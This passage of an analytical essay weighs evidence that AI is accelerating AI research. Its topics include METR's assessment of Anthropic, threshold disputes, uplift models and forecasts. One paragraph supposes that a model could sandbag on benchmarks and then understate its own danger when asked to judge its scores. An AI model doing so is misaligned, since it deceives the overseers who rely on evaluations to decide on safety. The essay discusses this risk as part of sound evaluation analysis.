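The formula for combining the estimates wouldn't transfer to AI research. An attack fails if any required step fails, so it makes sense to multiply the steps' chances of success. Research speedups don't combine that way. Suppose a project spends a third of its time on coding, a third on running experiments and a third on deciding what to do. If AI makes coding ten times faster and decisions twice as fast but leaves the experiments unchanged, multiplying gives a 20-fold speedup. By Amdahl's law, the project goes only about 1.9 times faster.

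SaferAI's models also cover only about the next year and treat AI's level of ability as given. If AI speeds up AI research, its ability next year depends partly on the uplift the panel is trying to estimate. The curve could still convert a score into uplift today, but forecasting would require a separate model of how uplift changes future scores. The curve also couldn't estimate uplift beyond the benchmark's hardest task, a limit AI reached on Cybench within about a year.

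Using language models as panellists could help with this subject because AI can change substantially during the months that a human panel takes. They would be useful for finding ambiguous questions before human experts see them. Using them to judge whether an AI company has crossed a threshold is much riskier, because a company that could choose between a fourfold and a 79-fold estimate by changing the model could get the answer it wanted from the same evidence. To prevent this, the company would at least have to fix the models and prompts in advance, include models from other developers and publish every estimate.

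A model might also have a stake in the result. Murray and colleagues note that benchmark scores can understate a system's abilities, either because testers didn't draw out its full abilities or because it deliberately performed badly, which is called sandbagging. If the same system then judged what its score implied, it could understate the danger a second time and give plausible written reasons. An older model would be less likely to share that stake but would have less information about what the newest systems can do. On one of the three benchmarks, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, which is the situation when a new model approaches a threshold.

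## Did measurements from inside an AI company settle the dispute?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that gave outsiders their first detailed look at how much AI speeds up research inside a leading AI company. If experts had disagreed mainly because they lacked direct evidence, the assessment should have brought them much closer together. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates sharply earlier within days. Others accepted that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising faster but explained the acceleration differently, or doubted that the scores meant much for real work. METR's team, which saw evidence that the public couldn't, wasn't unanimous either.

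### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

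Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. The news agency AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim, leaving open how far the gains carry over to work without clear answers.

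The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an online guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To detect a change of pace, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first. If the best score rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, the ratio would be 1.9.

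| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's judgment from all its evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader with only the public index data could therefore reasonably believe that the rate of progress had hardly increased or that it had nearly tripled. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, so they no longer distinguish the newest models well.

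Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. Adding the newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed with each other. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI wasn't yet making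 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

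These are good reasons for caution, but METR doesn't seem to have found what it expected. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration. Publishing the redacted evidence might not produce agreement. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

### One definition, several verdicts

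Anthropic's policy has a threshold for almost exactly the quantity METR was estimating. The company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects the rate of progress to double and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Between August and November, people applied this definition to much the same data and reached different conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
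| August | Anthropic's private version | The best estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but exceeding 2 was plausible |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it already |
| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra | Anthropic had already crossed it |
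| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | It had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave a simpler answer than the private version that METR read. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR was right, because nobody could measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

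METR's later interval leaves open whether the true ratio was above 2. Treating the interval, 1.5 to 2.8, as a rough probability distribution around the point estimate of 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that it was. Someone who thinks a company should declare a threshold crossed only when this is more likely than not would conclude that it shouldn't be declared here, while someone who wants early warning would conclude that it should, because a 40% chance of having missed the warning is high. Both positions are defensible because Anthropic's definition doesn't set a required level of confidence for the doubling itself.

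The baseline leaves more room for disagreement. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended rate that Anthropic achieved without significant help from AI. If that rate was 20% above the average for METR's period, a ratio of 2 on METR's measure would be about 1.7 on the policy's. But if AI was already speeding up the research in 2025, the rate without AI was lower than METR's baseline, and comparing the recent pace with that lower rate would give a ratio above 2.

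The dispute was about the threshold, not immediate danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had also agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. One of its objections was that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation, which became the central issue six months later.

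In its statement of 10 November, Anthropic didn't concede that METR had been right about July. The company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The phrase "observe or expect" allowed this, but it would work poorly in a forecast question. A question about whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met in 2026 would now resolve as "yes", but forecasters still wouldn't know whether progress had doubled.

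### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra takes three steps to get from a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift, and each depends on an assumption that no one can confirm from METR's public figures.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From overall progress to algorithms | Training computing keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms must supply all of the acceleration | Algorithms improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 |
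| From algorithms to researchers' labour | Labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, and only labour gets a boost | Labour uplift of about 4 to 9 |
| From the start of the speedup to today | Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce grows at its old rate | Labour uplift of perhaps 10 |

The first step is simple arithmetic. Let a be the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms, and x the factor by which algorithmic progress must speed up. If overall progress doubles while computing contributes as much as before, then

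ax + (1 − a) = 2

so x = 1 + 1/a. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast. If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The second step uses the square-root relationship between labour and algorithmic progress, so a threefold speedup requires a ninefold uplift. Ryan Greenblatt's version of the model gives labour slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which lowers the required uplift to about 7.4 (3^(1/0.55)). The assumption about computing for experiments has a much larger effect. If Anthropic had also given its researchers three times as much computing as the old trend would have provided, an uplift of only three would make algorithms improve three times as fast (√3 × √3 = 3).

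The third step is the least exact. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing made up for the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Once the pace of progress doubles, the difficulty rises faster, but a company can't suddenly hire twice as fast. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra says an uplift substantially above or below ten is plausible.

Cotra's figure is close to what Anthropic's own staff estimate. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, their average estimate was a 12-fold speedup from the best internal model. METR regarded this as very loose evidence. The agreement is interesting but easy to overrate, because a different assumption about computing for experiments would have given a three- or four-fold uplift.

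### Can researchers judge their own speed?

Staff estimates of productivity uplift have risen quickly. Anthropic's heavy users reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for an earlier model, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. Anthropic later gave a figure of 4x for Mythos. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings as well as coding, in each hour that passed without AI help. Greenblatt thought an uplift of this size very unlikely.

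A 2025 experiment by METR gives a reason to doubt such estimates. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers were doing on their own projects. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is out of date because they were using early-2025 models, but their misjudgment of AI's effect is still relevant.

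Repeating the trial proved difficult. By February, METR (2026) had newer data that suggested a speedup, but some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will understate AI's benefit. A controlled trial is therefore less decisive than it seems, and the problem would probably be worse at Anthropic, where staff would have to give up better models.

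METR's objections to Anthropic's February survey also apply to similar opinion polls. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing may have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". An emoji poll in a company chat has most of these problems and adds another, since colleagues can see how the vote is going.

If we follow Cotra's first two steps and assume that algorithms normally supply half of progress, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If staff overestimated threefold and the true uplift was 4, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. Both results lie within the range that METR said wouldn't surprise it. So we can't tell from the polls whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, even if we accept every other assumption.

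### Who changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its view the most. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the growth factor on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its model using each member's assumptions. Even the most aggressive forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

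The group had changed its mind about this quantity before. In April 2025, its model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. In December, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, with a new median of 2032 for a superhuman coder. Changes to the model, especially a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation, contributed more to the shift than new evidence about AI did. If METR's assessment is right, the December revision moved that estimate in the wrong direction.

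The group's new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was a large change even for Kokotajlo, who in August had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group compared several ways of reaching a date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
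| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The five forecasts give similar dates, but they aren't independent. Most of them depend on data from one company, and two use its employees' opinions of their own speed. The last method keeps only the simulations that match what has happened, which are fewer than 4% of the total. Those simulations are unusual for the model, and the fact that so few match is also a reason to doubt it. Lifland and colleagues' forecast moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May. They looked for the mistake in their model but reached no strong conclusion about it.

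Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly, because he had already believed the companies' public warnings. The assessment changed the views of people who had thought its result unlikely more than those of people who had expected it, as it should if they were reasoning consistently.

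Davidson treats the date of full automation and what happens afterwards as separate questions. He examines a loop in which better models do more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. The assessment gave him strong evidence that a given improvement in models adds more labour than he had thought. He learned much less about how far labour can raise the total effort when computing power for experiments is limited. A doubling of the pace is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps, but not against a ceiling at several times today's pace, which he finds more plausible.

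Davidson also argues that sceptics who accept that progress has doubled, but deny that AI did much of the work, still have some reason to expect a stronger feedback loop once AI does the research. Unless hiring or experimental computing sped up a lot, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would strengthen the link from research effort to better models. Davidson remains less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating.

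Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives weight to METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson is more cautious because METR wasn't confident in this finding and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. His caution seems right, since experts disagree about bottlenecks more than almost anything else in this subject, and readers can see METR's conclusion but not its reasons.

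### Other explanations for the speedup

The blogger nostalgebraist attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. On this account, Anthropic improved unusually slowly while other developers were already benefiting from the method, then improved quickly partly because it was catching up.

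Some of METR's results fit this explanation well. The acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR gives two possible reasons for the drop. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, and the other is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. But a catch-up should end once Anthropic has the same method as everyone else, and the newest internal models still showed fast progress. A catch-up also doesn't explain why so many researchers at Anthropic say AI is changing how they work, unless they are badly mistaken about its effect.

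In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI compared a single trend with separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Separate trends allow for both a jump and a change of slope when reasoning arrives. Someone with Anthropic's internal scores could make the same comparison. If Anthropic's reasoning models had improved at one steady rate from the beginning, the apparent break in October 2025 would be due more to the switch to reasoning models than to AI's help with research.

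Tadepalli (2026) offers computing for experiments as an explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for computing for experiments would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

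A rough calculation uses Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research computing. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. The company would certainly have had the money for more computing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and that more revenue pays for more computing.

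Whether 44% or 80% is the better figure depends partly on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers so productive, the whole effect could count as due to AI. The distinction between AI's effect and computing's still matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep increasing its research computing as quickly as it can copy software. It also matters for regulation, since Tadepalli's account supports limits on research computing. It matters less for Anthropic's threshold, because AI would probably still count as a substantial cause at 44%.

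### Twelve minutes of real work

Ramez Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising quickly but disputes what they imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. For each company's model, he uses its capabilities index to estimate its 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. The estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon on real internal work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google.

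The gap looks even wider for the leading model of early September. Naam's extrapolation gives it an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes on real work and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. In the spring, Greenblatt thought that horizons on companies' internal tasks were only two to three times shorter than on METR's, although he was estimating 50% horizons.

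An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks the AI fails for reasons unrelated to length. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for the AI. If 15% of tasks were impossible, perhaps because they depend on information the AI doesn't have, it would need to succeed on about 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's standard curve with b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the 94% horizon is only a sixteenth. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured 80% horizon a quarter as long, without any change in how well the AI handles the others. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the company would never measure an 80% horizon.

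This could explain part of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it. It wouldn't explain slow growth over time unless the impossible tasks also became more common. Staff may give better models harder work, which would have that effect. Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and he calls on it to do so.

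Naam's findings and METR's can both be correct. A researcher who checks an AI's work every few minutes might still get several times as much done, particularly if the AI runs many attempts at once. The short length of the tasks AI can complete reliably is much stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers than against it speeding them up. It supports the experts who accept a large uplift today but expect people to remain necessary for a long time. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 depends on AI working without those people, so Naam's objection counts more against that forecast than against METR's estimate.

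### What would separate the explanations

The competing accounts are all consistent with a year in which Anthropic's scores rose about twice as fast, but they make different predictions about the next few model generations.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI is doing more of the research | The pace keeps rising as internal models improve, even if research computing returns to its old trend |
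| Anthropic adopted reasoning training late | Its pace falls back towards that of other developers |
| Research computing grew faster | The pace follows research computing, and slows when its growth does |
| Benchmark gains carry over poorly to real work | Index scores keep rising quickly while horizons on the company's own tasks lag behind |

The late-adoption account is the easiest to test because it needs only the slope of Anthropic's index over another year. If the slope is still twice the old one after every developer has used reasoning training for a long time, late adoption can't explain it. Separating AI's labour from research computing requires knowing how much computing Anthropic's researchers used for experiments each quarter, which the company regards as sensitive.

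Anthropic could test whether recent improvements in AI's help caused the acceleration by randomly assigning some research teams to use a year-old model for two months while keeping every team's computing budget the same. If the teams with the newest model made no more progress than the others, the acceleration would have to come mainly from something else. The experiment could set back a company racing its competitors, and two months may be too short to judge research whose value appears later. But it would give more direct evidence about the cause than another index score, which would mostly confirm that the pace is high.

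### Can AI choose the experiments?

Evidence has begun to appear in the dispute over research judgment, or taste. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, a study designed to separate choosing experiments from coding them. Participants designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so an AI couldn't win by writing code faster.

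Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This is a demanding comparison, because the best of several attempts usually beats a typical expert by a wide margin. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is roughly a tenfold improvement over ten months, so if the trend was steady, December's models were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

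In the spring, Greenblatt thought AI with the taste of the best human experts was at least several years away. *TasteVal* is strong evidence against that estimate for research of this kind. It also weakens the argument from scarce computing, since getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment is like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. If labour and computing are equally important, this alone would make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3). That assumes the advantage carries over to a company's own research and that the company's researchers are no better than the recruited experts.

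The METR update of 20 November by Kinniment and colleagues gives a less favourable picture of AI's judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

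The results differ at least partly because the tasks differ. Jaffe and Sherburn need a measure of progress on each task to calculate how efficiently someone uses computing, and participants can use experimental results to correct a bad idea. A model has no comparable way to check whether METR would find an evaluation useful. It would need to know what METR has already tried, which risks METR worries about and what METR would do with the answer. Some of this is judgment, but some is information that a new human employee would also lack, so a fair test would give the model the same briefing and chance to ask questions as a new employee.

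Choosing a company's research direction probably lies between the two. A lab can score many of its experiments within days, as in *TasteVal*, but it may take a year to find out whether a new approach was worth pursuing. Measurement becomes slower and more subjective as tasks become more like choosing a direction. METR has to estimate how long some of its new tasks would take people instead of timing them, and it needs its own researchers to judge the results. The remaining disagreement is therefore moving towards work where tests take the most resources and their results are easiest to dispute.
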